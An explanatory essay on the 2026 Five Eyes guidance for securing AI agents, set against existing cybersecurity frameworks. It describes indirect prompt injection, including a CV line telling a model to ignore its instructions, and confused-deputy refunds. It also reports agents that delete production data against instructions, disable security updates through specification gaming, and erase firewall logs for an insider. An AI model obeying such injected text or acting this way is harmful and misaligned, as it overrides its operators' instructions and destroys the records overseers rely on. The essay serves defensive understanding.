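# Managing AI agent risk within existing cybersecurity frameworks: the 2026 Five Eyes guidance

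## What is an AI agent, and what did the Five Eyes agencies publish about it?

On 1 May 2026, six government cybersecurity agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide to the security of AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to plan and take actions through tools, with little or no human review of each step. Agents can change records, pay invoices or install updates, so an error or an attack can do more harm than it could in a system that only produces text. The agencies advise organisations to manage this risk within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, meaning the principles, safeguards and processes they use for other IT systems.

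### The parts of an agent

In the guidance, the agencies break this kind of agent into a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or move money on its own. The software around it makes it an agent by scanning its output for requests to use a tool, running the tool, and feeding the result back to the model as text. This loop repeats until the task is done.

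Suppose a company runs an agent that handles billing complaints, and a customer reports that the company charged her twice in March. Her ticket is the trigger, the agencies' word for a condition on which an agent acts. The software assembles a prompt from the company's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the text of the ticket. It adds a note that the same customer complained in January, which it retrieves from memory, a store that persists between tasks. The model then produces a plan to look up the account, compare the charges, check the refund rules, refund any duplicate and reply.

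The model first outputs a request to the account-lookup tool. The software runs the query, which returns two £40 charges made on the same day. A search of the company's policy documents, the external data in this example, finds the passage on duplicate charges. The model then outputs a request to the payment tool, which sends £40 to the customer. Finally, the agent replies to the customer and saves a new note to memory.

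Nobody at the company has read anything so far. With a chatbot, a clerk would have pasted in the ticket, read the suggested answer, looked at the account and then decided whether to pay, which gave the clerk a chance to notice if the chatbot had misread the ticket. When an agent misreads the ticket, the company pays before anyone has that chance. The US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), one of the six agencies that wrote the guidance, made the same distinction when it announced the guidance, saying that generative AI typically requires human validation, while developers design agents to operate autonomously.

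The agent also differs from a conventional refund script, which follows steps a programmer wrote, because the company gave it a goal and the model chose the steps. The agencies list long-term planning and the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the characteristics of an agent, and they warn that an agent may act differently on two prompts that look identical. Some agents can also create sub-agents and assign them parts of the job.

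### The security terms

A control is a specific technical or organisational safeguard that lowers a security risk. Examples include a payment system that rejects any refund above £100 and a rule that a manager must approve changes to that cap. Writing "never refund more than £100" in the agent's instructions is a much weaker control. In *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes a case disclosed by the founder of a technology company. The company's agent deleted production data while trying to fix a problem it encountered when carrying out a user's command, although its instructions explicitly told it not to guess or run destructive or irreversible commands.

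Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry for *least privilege* extends the principle to "processes acting on behalf of users", which fits an agent well. The refund agent needs to see the charges of the customer whose ticket is open, but not every customer's charges or the payroll. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, another of the six agencies behind the guidance, explains in *Least Privilege* (2025) how organisations drift away from the principle: people change roles and receive new privileges, but nobody revokes the old ones. An attacker who takes over such an account gets all the privileges it has accumulated.

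To apply least privilege, an organisation has to know which user or program is requesting access. Identity and access management covers the systems and processes it uses to establish the identity of each user or program and decide what each may do. If an agent used an employee's login, the records would not show which of the two had acted. The agencies want developers to give each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates.

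Zero trust means checking every request for access, wherever in the network it comes from. Older network designs tended to allow access to anything already inside. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), an earlier guide by several of the same agencies, describes zero trust as a mindset that "assumes a breach is inevitable or has already occurred". Under zero trust, the payment system would check the refund agent's authority for each refund, even if it had already approved others that morning.

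Defence in depth means using several overlapping controls so that one failure does not expose the whole system. The refund agent might have narrow access, a cap on payments, a person who approves unusual refunds and a log that the agent cannot alter. Any of these may fail, but an attacker would have to get past more than one.

Prompt injection is the attack that has no close equivalent when a clerk does the job. The attacker places instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. This works because the model receives its operator's instructions and the outside material together as text, with no enforced boundary between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has hidden a line in his CV that tells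 the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. The candidate never had access to the system. Security specialists call this variant indirect prompt injection.

A billing complaint could contain a similar hidden line telling the model to refund £90 to a different account. The customer cannot issue refunds but the agent can, so an agent that complied would be what the security field calls a confused deputy, a program that is tricked into using its high privileges for someone who lacks them. The payment is under the £100 cap, so the cap would not stop it, but the payment system could block it by allowing refunds only to the card that paid.

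### Authors, readers and legal force

Six agencies wrote the guidance: the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (the Cyber Centre), and the National Cyber Security Centres of New Zealand (NCSC-NZ) and the United Kingdom (NCSC-UK). The NSA's announcement and the Cyber Centre's, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, both describe joining the Australian agency, which suggests that it led the work. The NSA's press release is dated 30 April, presumably because of the time difference with Australia.

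The agencies wrote the guidance for developers, vendors and operators of AI agents in government, critical infrastructure and industry. The Australian landing page (2026) lists its audience as "Large organisations & infrastructure" and "Government", so a small firm with one off-the-shelf assistant is not the main audience. The guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models. It covers attacks on agents, weaknesses within them, and harm caused by an agent's own behaviour without an attacker.

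The guidance is non-binding advice. In the disclaimer, the agencies call the material general, say it is not legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. CISA (2026) told readers to "read and implement" the guidance, while the NSA only "encouraged" organisations to adopt its measures, but neither notice set a penalty or a deadline. The same agencies also help write stricter documents. For example, NCSC-NZ's least-privilege standard sets an expected minimum practice and reproduces controls from the New Zealand government's security manual that use the word "MUST".

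The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), notes that the guidance "does not carry the force of law" but thinks it may influence regulators' expectations and industry standards. Crowell & Moring point to a more specific route, through US defence contracts. The Department of Defense has signalled plans for mandatory cybersecurity requirements for the AI it acquires, and Congress has directed that these draw on existing cybersecurity reference documents as far as feasible. The guidance is now one of the few such documents about agents, so parts of it could become contract terms for suppliers.

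### What the guidance contains

The guidance is 30 pages long and contains more than 100 recommendations, by Mayer Brown's count. The opening part explains what agents are and which security problems they inherit from language models. It includes only one paragraph on the advice to use existing frameworks, but the agencies return to that advice elsewhere.

The guidance then covers five categories of risk, each with an invented scenario. Privilege risks come from giving an agent too much access, and design and configuration risks come from setting it up insecurely. Behaviour risks involve an agent acting in unexpected or harmful ways. Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and outside systems, which can let one failure spread. Accountability risks arise because it is hard to find out afterwards why an agent did what it did.

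The longest part of the guidance sets out practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. The agencies address the design stage mainly to developers, the development stage to developers and vendors, and the last two stages to vendors and operators. A company that buys its agents can therefore start with deployment and operation, and use the earlier stages as questions for its supplier. In a shorter part on future risks, the agencies ask the field to share intelligence about threats, develop better tests for agents, and analyse whole systems as well as their components.

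Appendix A lists what an organisation should have in place before it introduces agents. Most entries would suit any networked software: strong authentication, encryption, access credentials that expire when a job is complete, checks on suppliers, and incident response plans that staff test regularly. One entry that would be unusual in an ordinary IT checklist is for designers to make systems transparent enough to reveal "deception indicators".

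The May 2026 guidance was the first from the Five Eyes specifically about agents, but the agencies behind it had been treating AI as a branch of ordinary IT security for some time. In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and CISA led *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which already used nearly the same four stages as the 2026 guidance. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed it, according to the British agency's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. In January 2024 CISA (2024) announced *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a document led by the Australian agency on using AI systems securely. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which all six agencies behind the 2026 guidance helped write, followed in April 2024 and states that "AI systems are software systems". In May 2025 the NSA and partners (2025), who did not include Canada's agency, published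 *AI Data Security*, on the data that organisations use to train and run AI. The closest forerunner is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with agencies from all the Five Eyes countries, Germany and the Netherlands. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment plants. That document already defined AI agents and had a section on fitting AI into existing cybersecurity frameworks.

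### The two headline limits

In the guidance, the agencies say organisations should never grant an agent "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The agencies add that an agent may be the wrong choice for a repetitive task, since simplifying or dropping the process is sometimes less risky.

The first limit restates the principle of least privilege more strongly, and the rest of the guidance is consistent with it. The second is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it rules out many uses of agents, probably including the refund agent described above, which handles personal billing data and moves money. Yet the agencies open by observing that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Later they recommend human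 approval before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, and temporary credentials for "high-impact or privileged actions", which an organisation would have little use for if it kept its agents to low-risk work.

The conclusion of the guidance offers a way to reconcile these passages. In it, the agencies advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally, "beginning with clearly defined low risk tasks", and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. The deployment section also describes expanding access and autonomy in phases. On that reading, the second limit, on tasks, is a starting point that organisations can relax as evidence accumulates. But the agencies did not present it that way in the introduction, and their announcements differ. The Australian page includes the limit to low-risk tasks,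 while CISA's notice includes the limit on access but not the one on tasks.

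## Why do the agencies want agent risk handled inside existing frameworks?

The agencies give their reasons in a single paragraph of the guidance, headed "AI security as part of cyber security". They begin with the conclusion: organisations should handle AI security, agents included, within established cybersecurity frameworks and not as "a separate or standalone discipline". The reasoning behind it has four steps:

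1. AI systems are IT systems. They consist of programs running on ordinary machines, and networks connect them to other services.
2. They therefore face many of the same threats as other IT.
3. As organisations build AI into their business processes and infrastructure, the line between AI and non-AI security risks fades.
4. So organisations should apply principles that have already proved themselves, across the whole life of the system.

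The agencies think using existing frameworks is especially important for agents, because an agent's autonomy and complexity "can amplify conventional cyber risks". They expect this approach to lead to consistent governance, risk assessments that cover the whole system, and security practices that develop along with the technology.

The agencies name five of the proven principles as examples. Secure by Design means that the maker of a product treats customers' security as a core requirement, from the first plans to the product's retirement. Defence in depth and identity and access management were defined earlier. Continuous monitoring means watching a running system for signs of attack or failure, and incident response means containing the damage when something goes wrong and recovering from it. The list omits least privilege and zero trust, which the agencies rely on heavily elsewhere.

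Some summaries of the guidance claim more than the agencies did. CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents* describes the central message, in its own words rather than the agencies', as being that agents do not require an "entirely new security discipline". In the National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), the law firm Polsinelli wrote that agent risks "can and should be addressed" within established frameworks. The agencies wrote only "should", which is advice about where the work belongs. Adding "can" implies that the frameworks are adequate for the work, which the agencies give several reasons to doubt.

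### Shared threats and new ones

The first two steps hold for a large part of any agent. The refund agent runs on a server, holds keys to other systems and depends on code from outside suppliers. An attacker could steal and use one of those keys without knowing anything about language models. The agencies warn about keys that organisations never change or that several agents share. Security teams were dealing with unchanged and shared keys long before agents existed.

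In August 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA put the argument more bluntly in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, calling AI "a type of software system". They also argued that defences against inputs crafted to confuse a model are worth most once the rest of the system is secure. An attacker who wants the model to give a wrong answer can craft such an input, but he can also break into the computer it runs on and change the answer there.

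That is a good reason to do the basics first, but it is weaker for agents. An attacker who hides an instruction in a billing complaint does not need to break in, so securing the server does not make his attack any harder. Lai and Spring partly allowed for this. They accepted that AI-specific problems would remain after the ordinary work was done, and that confusing inputs are "practically different" from the bad inputs programmers already check for.

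The same difficulty comes up in a May 2026 publication for security leaders, in which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed three ways that poorly designed or governed AI can open new attack paths: excessive access, reliance on untrusted inputs, and automated actions without adequate safeguards. All three are familiar from older systems, but untrusted inputs are harder to screen when a model reads them. A conventional input check can reject a date in the wrong format, but no comparable rule can identify every sentence that a model might treat as an instruction.

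The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had tried to separate the familiar risks from the new ones in January. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists flaws in authentication and memory management among the risks that agents share with other software, and separates these from the risks that come from the model itself. Attackers can corrupt the data a model learns from or plant instructions in what it reads, and someone can build a hidden backdoor into it. A model that nobody has tampered with can also do harm, for instance through specification gaming, which means meeting the letter of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies' example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. No attacker is involved, and the agent may never exceed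 its permissions.

Threats that agents share with other systems justify using the same controls, but the agencies' argument also requires those controls to limit the threats peculiar to agents. To some extent they do. A £100 cap on refunds limits the loss from any single refund, whether the agent issued it because of a hidden instruction, a misreading or a bug. NIST observed that organisations were already using least privilege and zero trust against the new risks, along with novel techniques such as an instruction hierarchy, which trains or tells a model to rank its operator's instructions above text from elsewhere. NIST then asked the public whether some existing best practices might be inappropriate for agents. Comments closed on 9 March, less than two months before the agencies published their answer to much the same question.

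The third step, that the line between AI and cyber security is fading, is true of incidents but less clearly true of their causes. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action. Arguing over whether this was an AI incident or an access-control failure would be pointless, and a company that split the investigation between an AI team and a security team would probably do it badly. But the incident still has two causes that need different fixes: the agent had too much access, and the model complied with crafted requests. The agencies seem to accept this, since they tell organisations to strengthen "both established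 cyber security controls and AI-specific security practices".

### Three meanings of "existing framework"

The agencies use the word "framework" loosely. One entry in their appendix gives as examples zero trust (a principle), the Application Security Verification Standard (a published list of requirements for software) and OAuth2 (a protocol that lets one program act on a user's behalf in another). Elsewhere they advise organisations to align agent risks with their "existing security model and risk posture", which is different in every organisation. An existing framework can be a set of general principles, a published standard or list of controls, or an organisation's own processes, and the argument for using existing frameworks is stronger for some of these than for others.

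Using existing frameworks works best for principles, because they assume so little about the system. Defence in depth applies equally to a database and a language model. But because principles are so general, companies still have to work out most of the details of applying them. The agencies suggest, for example, that a second agent should check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. If both agents use the same model, a hidden instruction that gets past one may well get past the other, leaving the company with one layer of defence instead of the two it thought it had. Only someone who understands language models will notice that this setup falls short of defence in depth.

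The principles were proven on conventional systems, where a tester can usually check whether a control works. The agencies write that current security evaluations for agents only partly reflect real conditions and can give different results after minor changes in wording. They conclude that these weaknesses make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". This may be the most damaging concession in the document, because a company could apply all five principles and have no dependable way to tell whether they had worked.

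The argument is weakest on published standards, as the agencies partly admit. They mention gaps in security tools and "the immaturity of relevant standards". They also look at two catalogues that practitioners use to think through possible attacks. One is the Open Web Application Security Project's (OWASP) 2025 list of top risks for language-model applications, and the other is ATLAS, a collection of attack techniques against AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The agencies write that both focus on language models, so some attacks unique to agents "may not be fully captured or addressed". But their own reading list includes a newer OWASP list devoted to agents, which they do not discuss at that point, so the gap may have been somewhat smaller than they suggested.

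These catalogues are all about AI, so they are "existing" frameworks only in a loose sense. The same is true of the European standard ETSI EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended the standard in a blog post on the guidance, reprinted by New Business, in the same passage where it called established best practice "the starting point". If established frameworks can include ones recently written for AI, the advice to use established frameworks rules out much less than it first appears to.

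Australia's Information Security Manual, the government's catalogue of security controls, shows how an existing framework can cover AI. According to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*, the December 2025 edition substantially expanded the manual's AI controls, including requirements on the integrity of training data, fine-grained permissions and the filtering of outputs. The March 2026 edition made boards or executive committees accountable for AI, and barred the use of an organisation's data to train models without the data owners' informed and explicit consent. The June edition extended these controls further into everyday security operations and software development. The manual could evidently take in AI without a new discipline, but it needed new controls, and a company using an older edition would not have them.

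The updates may also have to come quickly. In June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They were worried mainly about attackers with powerful models, not about companies' own agents, but controls based on those assumptions become outdated when the assumptions do.

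An organisation's existing processes are only partly suited to managing agents. Most large organisations keep a register of their systems, approve changes, vet suppliers and plan for incidents, and they can include agents in each of these processes. Yet the agencies concede that governance mechanisms designed for people "do not always translate effectively" to agents. The company in the procurement scenario reviewed its agent's permissions only once, at deployment. This would be careless with a human buyer too, but often not disastrous, because the buyer might question a strange request or mention it to a colleague. An agent may do neither, and it can act faster than people can monitor. The agencies therefore want a central system to check the agent's authority for each action, which goes well beyond including agents in an annual access review.

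Risk assessment needs a similar change. Companies often assess systems one component at a time, which the agencies call "insufficient" for agents. In another of their scenarios, a small flaw in coordination makes several agents replan and hand tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some of them then produce false outputs, which others accept as true, and one agent picks a malicious tool that spreads harmful instructions to the rest. A reviewer who checked each agent separately could have passed most of them. The agencies recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. Analysts first identify the losses an organisation wants to prevent, then work out how interactions between parts could cause them. The method predates AI agents, so in one sense it is also an existing framework, though probably not one that many corporate security teams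 use.

### Does the low-risk limit make up for the gaps?

The agencies may advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because they know that existing frameworks will miss some failures and want those failures to do little harm. The guidance's closing advice to stay cautious until standards mature fits this explanation well. Restricting agents in this way is also ordinary risk management, since a company that cannot estimate how likely a failure is can still limit the damage it would do.

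It is hard to decide which tasks are low-risk, because even a modest task can come with access that an attacker can exploit. The guidance describes a company whose agent sorts support tickets and looks up account details. The company adds a scheduling component from an outside supplier without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker compromises the component, uses permissions that the system granted at start-up and never rechecked, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

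The agencies anticipate this and ask developers to ensure that an agent approved for low-risk work cannot move into riskier work on its own. This requires sound access controls and real separation between a company's systems. Limiting an agent to low-risk tasks therefore cannot replace these conventional controls, but it can partly make up for missing AI-specific ones. If the access controls work, a company can tolerate a model that outsiders can trick, because they gain little by tricking it.

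This only helps organisations that respect the limit, and the agencies' later publications are inconsistent about it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained the word "only" when it was last modified in September. But the NSA had encouraged organisations already using agents in the defence sector to follow the guidance, and some of their work is very likely sensitive. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems in cyber defence* (2026) records that the Australian Signals Directorate published advice in July on using agents in cyber defence. An agent that defends a network will often need access to sensitive parts of it.

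The British agency went further in August with interim advice for organisations that give agents significant autonomy. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner reported that the agency recognised that some agents have access to live production systems and make decisions there with little or no human intervention. It told organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they can accept, and to add safeguards where the consequences of failure would be too great. It also warned them not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), and said that formal guidance would eventually replace the advice. For these uses, the agency offered extra controls instead of the May guidance's limit on tasks. It still favoured integration, and wanted security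 teams to treat an agent's activity much as they treat a user's.

### One security team or two?

Much of the case for integration is practical. The refund agent connects to the payment system, the customer database and email. If the AI team's list of agents is separate from the security team's list of systems, the person responsible for payments may never learn that an agent can issue refunds, which a single inventory would show. Polsinelli's alert in the National Law Review also advises companies to develop or revise an inventory of their technology and to update their incident plans.

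A single framework also makes it easier to settle who is responsible for an agent. In the post that New Business reprinted, the British agency says that before connecting an agent to real systems or data, an organisation should decide who owns it, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it. Teams working under separate rules could easily reach different answers, or each assume that the other was responsible.

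A separate discipline would also cause delay, because it would first need its own standards, training and staff. Agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and security staff can restrict an account or isolate a server today. Lai and Spring raised a related complaint in 2023, that AI engineers were avoiding ordinary security practices and building up "technical debt", the later work created by shortcuts taken now. They also disliked the "mysticism" in discussions of AI. The agencies' objection to a standalone discipline is probably aimed in part at developers who think the usual rules do not apply to them. It also suits American policy, since Polsinelli notes that the White House prefers existing approaches and Congress has taken a similar line on defence contracts.

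Some of the agencies' own recommendations could support the case for specialist treatment, because they require skills that people who manage firewalls and passwords do not usually have. The agencies want developers to detect specification gaming with reward modelling, in which a second model learns to score an agent's behaviour. They also recommend interpretability tools, which help people examine how a model reached a decision, and tests designed to draw out unexpected abilities.

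None of this requires a separate discipline. A bank can employ cryptographers without keeping a separate risk register for encryption, and an AI specialist can report to the same head of security and use the same incident process as everyone else. The agencies do not say that existing staff and checklists are enough, and they tell organisations to train their people in AI, but a manager told to "use your existing frameworks" could still conclude that nothing more is needed. Even a company that buys its agents, and so leaves reward modelling to the supplier, needs somebody who knows enough to ask how it was done and judge the answer.

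## Which existing practices does the guidance apply to each agent risk?

In the guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners name more than a dozen existing standards, methods and catalogues, but they do not match these to their five categories of risk. The table below gives one interpretation of which practices address which risks, though several practices would fit in more than one row.

| Risk category | Typical failure | Established practice | Standard or method named |
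|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's broad access to approve payments | Least privilege, short-lived credentials, a check on every request | NIST SP 800-207 (zero trust), OAuth2 |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up | Secure defaults, segmentation, review of components before use | NIST Secure Software Development Framework, Application Security Verification Standard |
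| Behaviour | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates | Simulated attacks, hard limits on actions, human approval | MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists, for attacks only |
| Structural | An agent picks a malicious tool, which spreads harmful instructions to other agents | Supply-chain checks, approved lists of tools, isolation | SLSA, software bills of materials, System Theoretic Process Analysis |
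| Accountability | Several agents approve a wrong payment, and the logs do not show which one caused the error | Unified and protected logs, clear ownership | No logging standard; Causal Analysis using System Theory, for investigations |

The practices the agencies cite address some risks better than others. For privilege and design, the standards describe things a company can build. For behaviour, the agencies mostly cite catalogues of attacks, which are little help when an agent disables updates without being attacked. For accountability, they make many recommendations about logs but cite no standard for what a log of an agent's actions should contain. Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method for investigating incidents, depends on those logs. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the best-known American framework for AI risk, appears only in the reading list, and the agencies do not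 connect it to any recommendation.

### What the named standards do

NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020) describes a network in which one component decides whether to allow a request and another enforces the decision. The decision can depend on who is asking, the state of their device and how they have behaved recently. NIST applies this to applications and other non-human users as well as people, so it covers agents without any change to the text. NIST also describes zero trust as a set of principles rather than a single architecture, so two companies can both follow it and build quite different systems.

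The Secure Software Development Framework sets out how software producers should prepare their staff and tools, protect their code from tampering, release software with few vulnerabilities and deal with the ones that remain. The final edition on NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page is version 1.1. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) is a draft update that adds practices for continuous improvement and for reliable updates. The practice on updates matters for agents because a new model can change how an agent acts even if the rest of its code stays the same.

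According to Booth and colleagues, the framework suits any type of software development. It describes outcomes and leaves the methods to the producer, which makes it easier to apply widely. The agencies do not mention NIST's companion document, SP 800-218A, which adds practices for developing AI models. That document would probably help a company that trains models more than one that builds an agent around someone else's model.

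SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) addresses the narrower problem of whether a program is what its maker built. The system that builds the program signs a record of what it built and from which source code. Customers can check their copy against this record to detect whether someone altered or swapped it before it reached them.

Security teams use catalogues of attacks for threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack a system and how. MITRE's ATT&CK lists techniques that attackers have used against ordinary networks, such as stealing passwords or deleting logs to hide an intrusion. D3FEND, from the same organisation, lists countermeasures. ATLAS is the equivalent of ATT&CK for AI systems. For the refund agent, a team would use ATT&CK to consider how an attacker might steal the agent's key to the payment system, and ATLAS to consider instructions hidden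 in a complaint. The agencies name ATT&CK and D3FEND among the prerequisites for installing an agent and ATLAS in their advice on deployment, so they apparently expect a company to use both the general catalogues and the AI-specific one.

The agencies cite OWASP's general Top 10 as well as its lists for language-model applications and for agents. According to *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, a comparison by the security vendor Aikido, the general list concentrates on access-control failures, misconfigurations and injection (getting a program to treat data as commands). The 2025 edition of the general list added more on the supply chain. The first four entries on the agent list are hijacked goals, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of identity and privilege, and supply-chain vulnerabilities, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. These four overlap heavily with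 the agencies' own categories.

OWASP's list for agents also introduces the principle of least agency, which Aikido summarises as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This adds to least privilege because an agent with narrow access may still have too much autonomy. For example, an agent that can see only one customer's charges may still be free to issue her twenty refunds without asking anybody. The agencies do not use OWASP's term, but they similarly advise companies to increase an agent's autonomy in phases.

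### The baseline in Appendix A

Appendix A has 18 entries, ten on design and eight on development. The agencies call them prerequisites, so a company that still relies on permanent shared passwords would need to change that before installing its first agent. The agencies do not rank the entries or explain how a company can tell whether it has met one.

Half of the design entries are about access. The company should limit each permission to specific resources, operations and times, and any extra rights an agent needs for a sub-task should end when the sub-task does. Other entries are about how the system is built. The agencies want a sandbox (an environment closed off from other systems), limits on the rate of requests, and integrity and freshness checks, which confirm that messages are unaltered and recent. Without a freshness check, an attacker who recorded the approval of a £40 refund could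 send it again and collect another £40.

The development entries rely more on outside documents. They refer to the US defence department's guide to building security into software development, the Secure Software Development Framework, SLSA and the general attack catalogues. They also tell organisations to apply their existing governance policies.

Mayer Brown call the practices in the appendix "relatively mature", which is fair for nearly all of them. One exception is the entry on deception indicators. A less obvious one is the entry that limits organisations to components that the owner "fully understands and accepts the risks of". Read literally, this would rule out the language model, since the agencies write that complex models can behave in ways their creators did not foresee. The entry makes more sense as a requirement to know what a component can affect and what processes it may start.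 A company can meet that requirement for the refund agent by listing its tools and permissions, even if nobody can explain why the model chose a particular word.

### Unchanged, adapted and new practices

The guidance's recommendations fall roughly into three groups: practices that security teams can apply unchanged to agents, practices that need changing, and practices that most teams have never used. The agencies do not group them this way, and some recommendations are hard to place.

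Segmentation, which divides a network into parts with controlled connections between them so that trouble in one part cannot easily reach the rest, applies to agents unchanged. If the refund agent's part of the network has no route to payroll, the agent cannot reach payroll, even if an attacker, a bug or a misreading leads it to try. Short-lived credentials also apply, since an attacker who steals a key that expired when the refund went through cannot use it. So do encrypted connections between agents and services, and limits on how many requests an agent may send. All of these work outside the model, so their effect does not depend on how the model interprets its instructions. A company that buys its agents can also apply most of them without the supplier's help.

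Companies already use rollback to reinstall the previous version when an update goes wrong, but the practice needs adapting for agents. The agencies recommend mechanisms to return an agent to "known-good agent behaviours", which takes more work because those behaviours depend on the model, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the notes in memory as well as the code. If an attacker has planted a false note in the refund agent's memory, reinstalling the code leaves the note in place. If a supplier hosts the model and has withdrawn the old version, the company cannot restore it. Even a complete restoration does not recover refunds the agent has already paid, and it may not reproduce the earlier behaviour exactly, since an agent may, as the agencies accept, act differently on identical prompts.

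Approved tool lists adapt the lists that many companies use to control which programs may run on their computers. Agents choose among the permitted tools partly by reading their descriptions, and the agencies warn that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They therefore recommend a standard format for descriptions that avoids persuasive language. Conventional lists don't need this precaution because they only control whether a program may run.

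Separation of duties needs a similar change. Companies have long prevented the employee who orders goods from also approving the payment. The agencies suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that the agent that reads outside material is not the one that acts. This could work well for the refund agent if a reader extracted the date and amount of the disputed charge and passed only those two values to a separate agent with payment rights. An instruction hidden in the complaint would then be much less likely to reach the paying agent. A free-text summary might still carry the instruction, so the benefit depends on how strictly the company limits what passes between the two.

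Monitoring for goal drift is new to most teams. Goal drift means that an agent gradually starts to pursue something other than its assigned objective, for instance closing complaints quickly instead of resolving them. The agencies recommend comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. Administrators already check server settings this way, but goals are harder to compare because two descriptions can express the same goal in different words, and an agent's stated objective may not be the one its actions serve. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents for power grids, vehicles and similar systems, lists goal drift among the quantities that developers can measure and report directly. Corporate security teams can therefore borrow existing methods, although they are unlikely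 to have used them before.

Reward modelling is even further from ordinary security work, because developers do it while training a model. Using agents to check other agents is closer to the familiar rule that two people must approve a sensitive action, although two copies of one model can share a weakness. The agencies want several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. For high-stakes actions, they also want a person's approval.

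Of the new practices, reward modelling is mostly the supplier's job, but in the parts of the guidance written for vendors and operators, the agencies also recommend monitoring for goal drift and using a second agent to check tasks. A company that only buys agents would therefore have to learn some unfamiliar skills or pay someone who has them.

### The patching agent

One of the agencies' scenarios shows that ordinary practices can do a lot even against a risk the agencies classify as behavioural. A company sets up an agent to install software updates on its devices and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch to every device and, "while you are at it", to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and the company loses any record the logs held of the employee's activity.

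The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but the agent did nothing unusual. It carried out the employee's request to delete the logs, using access that the company had given it and that the employee lacked. This makes the agent a confused deputy, like the procurement agent that the agencies discuss under privilege risks.

The company could have stopped the attack by verifying callers against user groups, as the agencies recommend. An employee outside IT would have failed that check before the model processed his request. The company could also have restricted the agent's account, because an agent that installs patches needs to change program files but not firewall logs.

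Restricting the account is hard because update software usually runs with administrator rights, and an administrator can normally delete logs on the same machine. The logs therefore need their own protection. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. A company can also copy each entry to a separate server as soon as the device records it, so that the agent could delete only the local copy. Al-Refai and colleagues list tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration, as a requirement for holding an agentic system accountable. These logs would show the company that entries had been deleted, but would not prevent the deletion.

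Protecting the logs matters most if the employee belongs to the IT group, because he would then pass the check on the requester's identity. NIST concedes that under zero trust, a malicious insider with valid credentials may still reach anything his account is allowed to.

NIST anticipated much of this scenario in its 2020 zero trust publication, which warns that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker has no right to perform, and that such agents may face weaker authentication than people do. NIST was writing about software that manages network security, but the warning applies almost word for word to the patching agent. This is good evidence for the agencies' view that existing frameworks address a large share of agent risk.

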